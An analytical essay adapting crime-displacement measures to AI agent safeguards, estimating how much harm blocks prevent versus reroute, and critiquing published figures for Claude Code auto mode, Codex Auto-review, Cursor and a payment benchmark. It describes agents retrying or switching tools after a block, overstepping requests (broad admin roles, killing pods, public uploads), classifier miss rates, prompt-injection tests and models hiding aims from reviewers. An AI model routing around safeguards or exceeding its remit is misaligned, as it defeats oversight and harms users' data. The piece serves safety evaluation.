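| Area | Before | After | Expected after | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 207 | 110 | 213.7 | 103.7 |
| Buffer | 178 | 157 | 183.8 | 26.8 |
| Control | 308 | 318 | | |

The WDQ is 26.8/103.7, or 0.26. Guerette prints 0.411, which doesn't match his counts, although his net total of about 131 prevented crimes does. The diffusion, which he calls a very favourable finding, could be chance. If each crime is an independent event, a count's variance is about equal to the count. The 95% range for crimes prevented in the buffer, allowing for chance in the control area too, is then about −20 to 73. The evidence for the net total is stronger, with a range of about 50 to 211.

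The same arithmetic works for an agent's tools. Suppose a company puts a safeguard on shell uploads. The likely substitutes are the email and browser tools. The control is the database console, through which agents sometimes delete shared tables by mistake. Deleting a table is not another way to send a file, so the safeguard should not affect these deletions, but both kinds of harm should rise as staff give agents more work. The company counts completed harms for a month before the change and a month after it. The counts must come from an independent check, such as a scan of outgoing data, because a log of blocks would cover only the guarded tool.

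| Route | Before | After | Expected after | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks by shell upload | 80 | 30 | 88 | 58 |
| Leaks by email or browser | 40 | 62 | 44 | −18 |
| Tables lost through the console | 100 | 110 | | |

The WDQ is −18/58, or −0.31. Nearly a third of the leaks prevented at the shell reappeared elsewhere, so the net reduction was 40 leaks. The company would have reported 58 if it had looked only at the shell.

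Even a net benefit of 40 leaks may be an overestimate. Suppose users also leak files by hand, which the scan doesn't detect, and these leaks rose from 5 a month to 30. The trend would explain an increase to 5.5, so the other 24.5 are extra. Including them brings the WDQ to −0.73 and reduces the net benefit to 15.5 leaks. The quotient only measures displacement to routes the analyst included in the buffer.

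### Choosing the buffer and allowing for chance

Guerette gives three criteria for a buffer: there should be a reason to expect crime to move there, its size should be in proportion to the treated area, and nothing else should be affecting it at the same time. All three apply to tools. A buffer that included every data incident in a large company might contain 2,000 a month, and chance alone could easily change that total by 100, which would hide an increase of 18. A buffer limited to email would miss leaks through the browser. If the company added an email filter in the same month, leaks by email might fall for that reason, and the shell safeguard would seem to have reduced them.

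The calculation assumes that leaks and lost tables would have grown at the same rate without the safeguard. A company can check this by comparing the two counts over several earlier months. If they often moved in different directions, it needs another control.

Bowers and Johnson require crime to fall in the target area before a rise nearby can count as displacement. If shell leaks had stayed on trend, the extra leaks by email would need another explanation. The quotient is also unstable when the fall is small, because a small change in P_R can change it greatly.

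In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) says he created the weighted displacement difference because there was no way to put confidence intervals around the WDQ. The new statistic allows them, and it also needs only counts from before and after the intervention.

A difference is also easier to interpret for the agent's tools. With the same assumption of independent incidents, the net 40 prevented leaks have a 95% range of about −7 to 87, so the company can't rule out that the safeguard did nothing. More than half of that uncertainty comes from the control, so a control with more incidents would narrow the range. Real incidents tend to cluster, which would make the true range wider. For example, one user with a bad script might cause ten leaks in an afternoon.

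### How often crime moves

In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd and colleagues (2010) describe what they believe was the first study to make displacement its main outcome. They chose two sites in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with concentrated drug and violent crime and the other with concentrated prostitution. Guerette's summary of the results reports signs of diffusion in the surrounding areas after an intensive police crackdown, along with a fall in general disorder there. The study focused on immediate displacement to nearby areas, so it is weaker evidence about offenders who moved across the city or changed their methods.

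Guerette also reports a review he did with Kate Bowers. They began with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding, for instance with better locks. In 102 of these evaluations, the researchers had looked for displacement or diffusion, often in several forms.

| Type | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
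| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of examinations that found evidence consistent with any displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. Guerette warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Only 13 allowed a comparison of the amounts of crime displaced and prevented. In those, the displaced crime was, on average, less than the crime prevented, which is the basis for the review's claim that displacement is usually partial.

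Displacement and diffusion appear equally common overall only when the spatial results are included. In the other 300 examinations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. These non-spatial types are closer to what an agent does when it changes tools or targets.

Other reviews that Guerette cites also found little displacement. Only three of the 33 studies in Eck's 1993 review found a substantial amount. In Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies, 40% found none and the rest found at least some. The evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, examined 383 buffer zones and found diffusion in 23% and displacement in 2%. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* concludes from that programme that policymakers' fears of displacement look unfounded.

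### Bogotá and the dispute over property crime

A much larger experiment gave a less reassuring answer. In 2016, Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, to extra policing, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both or neither. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 756 segments chosen for extra policing received 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92, for eight months. The researchers also measured crime on 77,848 other segments within 250 metres of the experimental ones.

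They estimate that the two measures together prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies about 900 extra crimes nearby and a quotient of −9. The quotient means little because the 100 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The increase of 800 isn't either, but the results appear to rule out a city-wide fall in crime of more than 2–3%.

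Property crime rose by an estimated 990 and violent crime fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that thieves keep their motive and go elsewhere, while someone whom the police stop from committing a crime of passion may not form the intention again. The figures for the most serious violence are uncertain. The 2019 version gives a 5% fall in homicide and rape in its abstract but a 1% fall in homicide and sexual assault in its introduction. Blattman and colleagues published the article in 2021, and CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing research, rates the study as very rigorous and its effects as mixed.

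Two reviews, from 2012 and 2016, concluded that targeted policing in the United States tends to benefit nearby streets too. Blattman and colleagues object that the typical study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and that some looked only one or two blocks away or measured crime after the extra policing had ended. Of nine better studies with more than 15 control units, they count six that found benefits spreading nearby and three that found harm nearby. They argue that the combined results of the earlier studies are consistent with even large harmful spillovers.

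But property crime doesn't always move. Guerette reports that new identification checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign that offenders shifted to a range of other crimes. Better security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles reduced robberies there without an apparent rise in other robberies. An offender's motive may last, but the next opportunity also has to be close, familiar and worth the effort. Cases where offenders did move fit this explanation. In two studies cited by Blattman and colleagues, drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid checkpoints.

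The distinction suggests that a blocked agent is more likely to try another route when the harmful action was a means to finish the user's task. An agent blocked from uploading customer records to reproduce a bug still has to reproduce the bug. If the harmful action was a slip, such as a deletion command with the wrong folder in it, a block may be enough, because nothing in the task calls for deleting that folder. A company could test this by sorting its blocks into these two groups before looking for displacement.

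### Following the person instead of the place

Crime counts by area can't show whether the same people committed the crimes in both places. When police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, some people claimed that it had moved to another drug market. According to Guerette, a closer look showed that the other market sold heroin, was much smaller and had attracted none of the marijuana dealers. In London, after street closures and intensive policing of a prostitution market, researchers found little evidence that the women had relocated. Many were not committed to the trade and gave it up when it became riskier and harder.

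For agents, the equivalent is to follow the user and the data after the block. A session usually ends within hours, but the user's goal can last for days. The company could record which file the blocked agent tried to send and who asked for it, then look for that file leaving by any route over the following week. It would have to search the user's other sessions, colleagues' sessions, and email sent without the agent. Briefly interviewing a sample of users could fill some gaps, since a user who sent the file from a phone may be the only person who knows.

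Such a search needs a comparison group, because some users would have sent the file by hand anyway. The obvious design, randomising runs, can fail badly when users start again. Suppose there are 1,000 runs with the safeguard and 1,000 without it, and 40 in each group would have ended in a leak. The safeguard stops 20. Twelve of the users it stopped then open new sessions that happen to be among the unguarded runs, and the records leak there. The company counts 20 leaks with the safeguard and 52 without it, because the 12 displaced leaks are counted in the unguarded group, and reports that the safeguard prevented 32. But total leaks fell only from 80 to 72, so it prevented 8.

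Randomising by user keeps all of a person's sessions in the same group. If colleagues pass work to each other, the company should randomise by team. Blattman and colleagues faced a similar problem and divided control streets into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those 250 to 500 metres away and those further out. They tested the nearer groups for spillovers and used unaffected streets as the comparison. A company could measure distance by access to the data. A user's other sessions would be closest, then the same team's sessions, then those of other teams that can open the file. Teams that can't open it would be the safest comparison, provided their work is otherwise similar. Randomising by user or team gives fewer independent units than randomising by run, so it needs more data to detect the same effect.

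### Why partial displacement is a poor assumption for agents

Displacement among human offenders is often incomplete, plausibly because changing what they do takes effort. Guerette explains that offenders tend to stay with familiar places, targets and tactics, need time to find new ones, and may run into rival offenders who control them. If a local shop improves its security, for example, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one instead. Guerette cautions that much of this theory is untested.

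An agent has few of these difficulties. It already has its list of tools in context, and a second attempt takes seconds. The workarounds that Davidovich and colleagues recorded, though on harmless tasks, suggest that the effort of finding another route does little to stop an agent. The finding that crime displacement is usually partial is therefore not evidence about agents, and it doesn't support a vendor's assumption that half of the blocked harm stays prevented.

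A company also shouldn't expect benefits to spread as they do among offenders. A burglar who hears about patrols may avoid several streets for weeks, but an agent in a new session has no record of an earlier refusal unless the software stores it or the user mentions it. Within one session, the refusal stays in the agent's context. It might make the agent more careful with other tools, but it might equally lead the agent to use the tool that the safeguard doesn't cover.

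The average from many crime studies is also a poor guide because a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Burglars differ in skill, habits and need, so some give up when others don't, but runs of the same model are likely to be much more alike when given similar tasks and the same refusal. If the model tends to switch to an unguarded browser, nearly all the blocked harm may move there, and an update to the model could change that within a day.

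In some ways, agents are easier to study than offenders. Blattman and colleagues had to survey about 24,000 residents because people don't report every crime to the police, but a company can log every call its agents make, at least through the tools it controls. It can also repeat a run, whereas researchers can't replay events in a city. A team can restart a run in a sandbox from the point of the block, once with the email tool available and once without it, to measure how much harm moves to email for that model and task.

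Unlike the agent, users have to make an effort to get around a block. A user who wants to send the file by hand has to find it, open another program and perhaps explain the decision to a colleague later. Some won't bother, like the shoplifter, so the crime studies are a better guide to this route than to anything the agent does. The comparison is still loose, because most users believe their task is legitimate and may see the block as a fault to work around. Sandbox runs can't show how many users do this, so a company would have to study its own staff, randomising users or teams and following the data after the session ends.

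## Reporting prevented and remaining harm, and reading published figures

Once a company has tracked what its agents do after each block, it has to report the results as figures that an outsider can check. Suppose it runs an agent 2,000 times in a sandbox filled with fake customer records, with a safeguard in 1,000 randomly chosen runs and without it in the other 1,000. The harm is again a leak of those records, with at most one leak per run. All the numbers in this example are invented.

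### From 140 blocks to 20 prevented leaks

The log of the guarded runs contains 140 blocks. Reviewers find that 60 of them stopped actions that would not have leaked anything. They link the other 80 by effect, which gives 32 attempt series. The agent leaked the records on a later attempt in 12 of these series but not in the other 20.

| What the company counts | Total | Overstatement of prevented leaks |
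|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 140 | 7 times |
| Blocks on harmful proposals | 80 | 4 times |
| Series with at least one of those blocks | 32 | 1.6 times |
| Series with a block and no leak | 20 | None |

Removing duplicates cuts the count from 80 to 32, which is still 60% too high because the safeguard only delayed the leak in 12 of the 32 series.

In another 8 series, the safeguard missed the first attempt. These series contain no block, so they are missing from all four counts. Adding them to the 12 gives a residual harm of 20 leaks. The unguarded runs ended in 40 leaks, so the safeguard prevented 40 − 20 = 20. (The retry model gives the same totals for 40 series with a catch rate of 0.8 and a retry probability of 0.75.)

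Counting series and comparing runs won't always give the same figure. Suppose the unguarded runs had ended in only 34 leaks. The safeguard would then have prevented 14, even though the log shows 20 blocked series without a leak. Some of the blocked uploads might have failed anyway, or false blocks might have pushed the agent into some of the 8 leaks that no block preceded. The company should report 14 as its main figure.

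With so few leaks, chance also affects the estimates. The 95% interval for prevented harm runs from about 5 to 35 leaks per 1,000 runs, and the interval for residual harm runs from 13 to 31. A company that reported only "20 leaks prevented" would hide the possibility that the safeguard prevents very few leaks.

Next, the reviewers link the same 80 blocks by tool and destination instead of by effect. Suppose this splits them into 50 series, and only 5 of the 12 later leaks used the same tool and destination as an earlier block. The log now seems to show 45 prevented leaks. The comparison with the unguarded runs still gives 20, because it depends only on the number of leaks. A company without unguarded runs can't make this comparison, so its readers need to see both figures, 20 and 45.

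### What to include in the report

The following table lists the least that a reader needs, completed for the invented log.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Difference in leaks per 1,000 runs between no safeguard and the safeguard on throughout, whatever the agent does after a block |
| Agent, safeguard and tasks | Version of each, and how the company chose the tasks |
| Kind of block | Refusal with a one-sentence reason, after which the agent may continue |
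| Horizon | Midnight on the day after the run |
| Linking rule | Same effect, whole run |
| Blocks | 140, of which 80 stopped harmful proposals |
| Attempt series | 40, of which 32 contained a block |
| Harm without the safeguard | 40 leaks (95% interval 30 to 54) |
| Residual harm | 20 leaks (13 to 31) |
| Prevented harm | 20 leaks (5 to 35) |
| Second linking rule (same tool and destination) | Count from the log rises from 20 to 45; comparison of runs unchanged |

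The entry for blocks should state which refusals the total includes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves it off the list of recent blocks and out of the counts that trigger a pause. Two teams could therefore report different totals for the same sessions. OpenAI's Codex separates time-outs from denials and tells the agent that a time-out alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

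The 60 blocks that prevented no leak also need a breakdown, because some of them may have stopped the agent from finishing the user's task. Hashemi Rad and colleagues give such a breakdown for 1,242 retail episodes in which the customer wanted nothing forbidden. A defence called Tool-Guard blocked 32 calls, none of which the task authorised. Another defence, Policy-Guard, blocked 374 calls.

| Calls that Policy-Guard blocked | Number |
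|---|---|
| Not authorised for the task | 52 |
| Authorised, and passed later in the episode | 175 |
| Authorised, but never approved | 147 |

Many of the 175 calls needed a step such as the customer's confirmation first, so blocking them did little harm. The 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, and the agent failed the task in 100 of those. If the company published only the total, a reader could not tell a short delay from a lost order.

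A breakdown of blocks by reason is less useful. *POLAR* attributes 48% of its blocks to the rule on effects outside the system, but cautions that such counts don't establish how much harm the rule prevented.

### A payment benchmark with separate counts

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports more of these items than most. Uchibeke works for the company whose safeguard he tested, a rule-based check on every transfer that an agent requests. The benchmark replays 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated bank's agent send money. He ran the attacks against fourteen models, with and without the check.

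The check denied 187 transfer calls at the three levels of the contest where the rules allowed payments only to some recipients. These calls came from 172 evaluations, 15 of which also contained a successful payment. Uchibeke reports both totals and warns that the check did not block everything in all 172 evaluations. He also compares 68,970 cases matched by model, prompt and form of replay. Without the check, 105 of them ended in a forbidden payment, and with it, none did. The number of denials is therefore about 1.8 times the number of cases in which the check kept money from a forbidden recipient.

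At another level, the agent had no right to make any payment, but it was instructed to try and promised that a guard would step in. The check denied 9,385 calls in 4,960 evaluations. Without the check, 24% of evaluations at this level contained a successful payment. At that rate, the guarded evaluations would have contained about 4,830 successful payments, so the number of denials overstates the difference the check made roughly twofold. The 4,830 is not a count of losses either, since most of the unguarded payments went to the bank's own mailboxes.

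Uchibeke also puts an upper limit on the true rate behind his result of zero. If none of S independent cases shows an event, the true rate is below 3/S with 95% confidence. The 69,297 guarded evaluations at the three restricted levels came from only 790 contest sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to resemble each other. In the unguarded runs, one session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Uchibeke therefore uses the number of sessions as S, which gives an upper limit of 0.38% instead of the 0.004% that the number of evaluations would give.

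The agent had only one tool that could move money, so the benchmark can't show what happens when a second route is open. It also includes no ordinary customers, and Uchibeke says it can't be used to estimate how often the check blocks legitimate payments.

### Anthropic's planted commands

The best-known figures on Claude Code's auto mode come from the study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor running the study replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so readers can calculate how often both or neither stopped the command.

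| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

This is good evidence that the classifier recognises clearly dangerous commands far more often than these testers do. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers were not risking their own code. Their refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

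The 89% is a catch rate and doesn't measure the share of harm prevented. Anthropic changed only the text that the tester saw, so nothing dangerous ran and the agent had made no attempt of its own that it could continue. To measure prevented harm, Anthropic would need to collect dangerous commands that the agent itself proposes in a disposable system and let each run continue after the block.

The catch rate also depends heavily on the commands in the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One cause was that the classifier doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did review, the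 classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| 52 actions from real sessions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks by Ji and colleagues | 81% |

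These rates don't contradict each other, as Ji and colleagues say of the last two. The tests used different tasks, and Anthropic changed the classifier between some of them. A company should find the test most like its own work before putting any of these rates into the retry model.

Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits, warning that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic. In its engineering post, it calls the 17% "the honest number", although with 52 actions the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the same post, it describes auto mode as a substantial improvement over running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

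### Anthropic's flagged sessions

A second comparison covers harm that actually happened in sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. In May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions its safety pipeline had flagged from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

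Anthropic presents this result under the heading "Auto mode prevents more harmful actions". Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that manual approval was "more than twice as likely" to result in such harm. Both wordings imply that the mode caused the difference, but users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do the same, serious damage will be more common in manual sessions even if the classifier makes no difference.

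A comparison by session could also understate the benefit of auto mode. Vorwerck writes that Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since the change to auto mode. If auto-mode sessions are also longer overall, each one gives the agent more chances to do damage.

The share of flagged sessions that contain serious unrequested harm also depends on how many sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain such harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because a block makes a session more likely to be flagged, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both modes. Nothing suggests that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the two percentages alone.

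The figures do support the claim that serious harm still occurs in some auto-mode sessions. Few companies publish any figure for residual harm, and the severity scale makes this one more informative than a count of incidents. To show that auto mode reduces harm, Anthropic would have to report the number of sessions and flags in each mode, with uncertainty intervals, and assign the default mode to users at random. That would measure the benefit only over manual approval. Measuring the harm prevented compared with no safeguard would require a third group, run in a sandbox with the checks off.

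### Attacks with and without the safeguard

Anthropic also published a comparison of this third kind. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times.

| Agent | Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
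| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |

Claude Code had less residual harm than Codex, but its safeguard, auto mode, prevented fewer than one successful attack in a thousand in this test, because the models almost never followed the hidden instructions even without it. In Codex, the sandbox and the reviewer together prevented about 13 successful attacks in a hundred. A buyer who wants the safest product would look at the residual harm, while an engineer deciding whether a safeguard is worth using would look at how much harm it prevents.

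The zero is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. That limit comes from applying the rule of three to the 72 scenarios, because repeating a scenario ten times doesn't produce ten independent cases. Anthropic notes that the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and that a newer version of Auto-review could change the result for Codex.

### The "prevented" incidents and Gusto's 10%

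Anthropic also describes three incidents that auto mode prevented among its own staff. Two have come up already: Claude's attempt to publish a report after an upload to an internal drive failed, and its command to kill processes across two thousand pods. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic says that in each case Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user, which a count of blocks would not show.

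The incidents show that the classifier can stop actions that looked dangerous. How much harm it prevented depends on facts that the descriptions leave out, such as whether the report was confidential and what the user decided afterwards. Granting too broad a role does no damage until someone misuses it, so blocking that grant prevented a risk of loss. Anthropic could take a random sample of blocks and describe how each series of attempts ended.

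The failed upload is an awkward example of prevention because a false block on the internal drive could have sent Claude to the public site just as the failure did. The same safeguard would then have both prompted the dangerous proposal and stopped it. The log would show two blocks, even though the incident might not have happened without the first.

Vorwerck also reports that, in Gusto's own analysis, roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a denial. She calls this evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. To find out whether they did, Gusto could have two people sort a sample of its denials and check what the agent did next.

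### Cursor's 4% and 7%

Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode contain at least one interruption. If chats averaged 25 reviewed actions, there would be about one block per chat on average, but those blocks could be spread over most chats or concentrated in a few where the agent kept trying. The 7% includes only chats in which the user was interrupted, so the share of chats with any block is unknown.

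The two figures support a claim about convenience, which is largely how Gomes and McPeak use them. They mention that some business customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. A fall from 40% to 4% means fewer obstacles for the agent, but a classifier that allowed everything would score even better on this measure. Gomes and McPeak call the data early and give no figure for harm. They could complete the data by reporting what agents did after a sample of blocks and how often a chat ended in damage.

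They do describe one check that other developers should copy, which is to run the same case repeatedly to find verdicts that vary, such as six allowed and four blocked. An agent that tried such a call up to three times would have a 94% chance of getting it through, so a catch rate based on single decisions can greatly overstate how often a persistent agent is stopped.

### OpenAI's seven denials

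Of the three companies' reports, the one by Trębacz and colleagues comes closest to showing what the agent does after a block. Their diagram of OpenAI's internal use of Codex starts with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After those denials, the agent continues by a safer path in 4 cases and stops to ask the user in 3. They label the diagram illustrative and note that the ratios vary with the setting.

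It fits their statement that Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases after a denial, and it supports the modest claim that a denial often doesn't end the work. But the diagram doesn't include retries or reroutes, although Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for attempts to game the reviewer. Even if the seven were a random sample of real cases, finding no further attempts among them would be consistent with a true rate of further attempts as high as 35%. The three questions to users also leave their series unresolved, since a user may approve the action.

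A complete account would need the actual number of denials, the share followed by another attempt, a definition of "acceptable" that someone outside the team could apply, and an estimate of what the denied actions would have done. Without that estimate, the harm prevented can't be calculated, even if every denial was followed by acceptable behavior.

The catch rates in the same post also need careful reading. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks by hidden instructions, but a footnote gives a rate of 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review allowed many of the extra misses because they weren't serious enough. The 96.1% on a harder test is the share of runs in which Auto-review would reject at least one action. If a run contained three harmful actions and the reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each,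 it would pass this test 87.5% of the time, even though half of the harmful actions would go through on average.

None of these figures covers the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still delete the user's own files. Trębacz and colleagues state this limit. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could act where the reviewer doesn't check or make a harmful request appear harmless.
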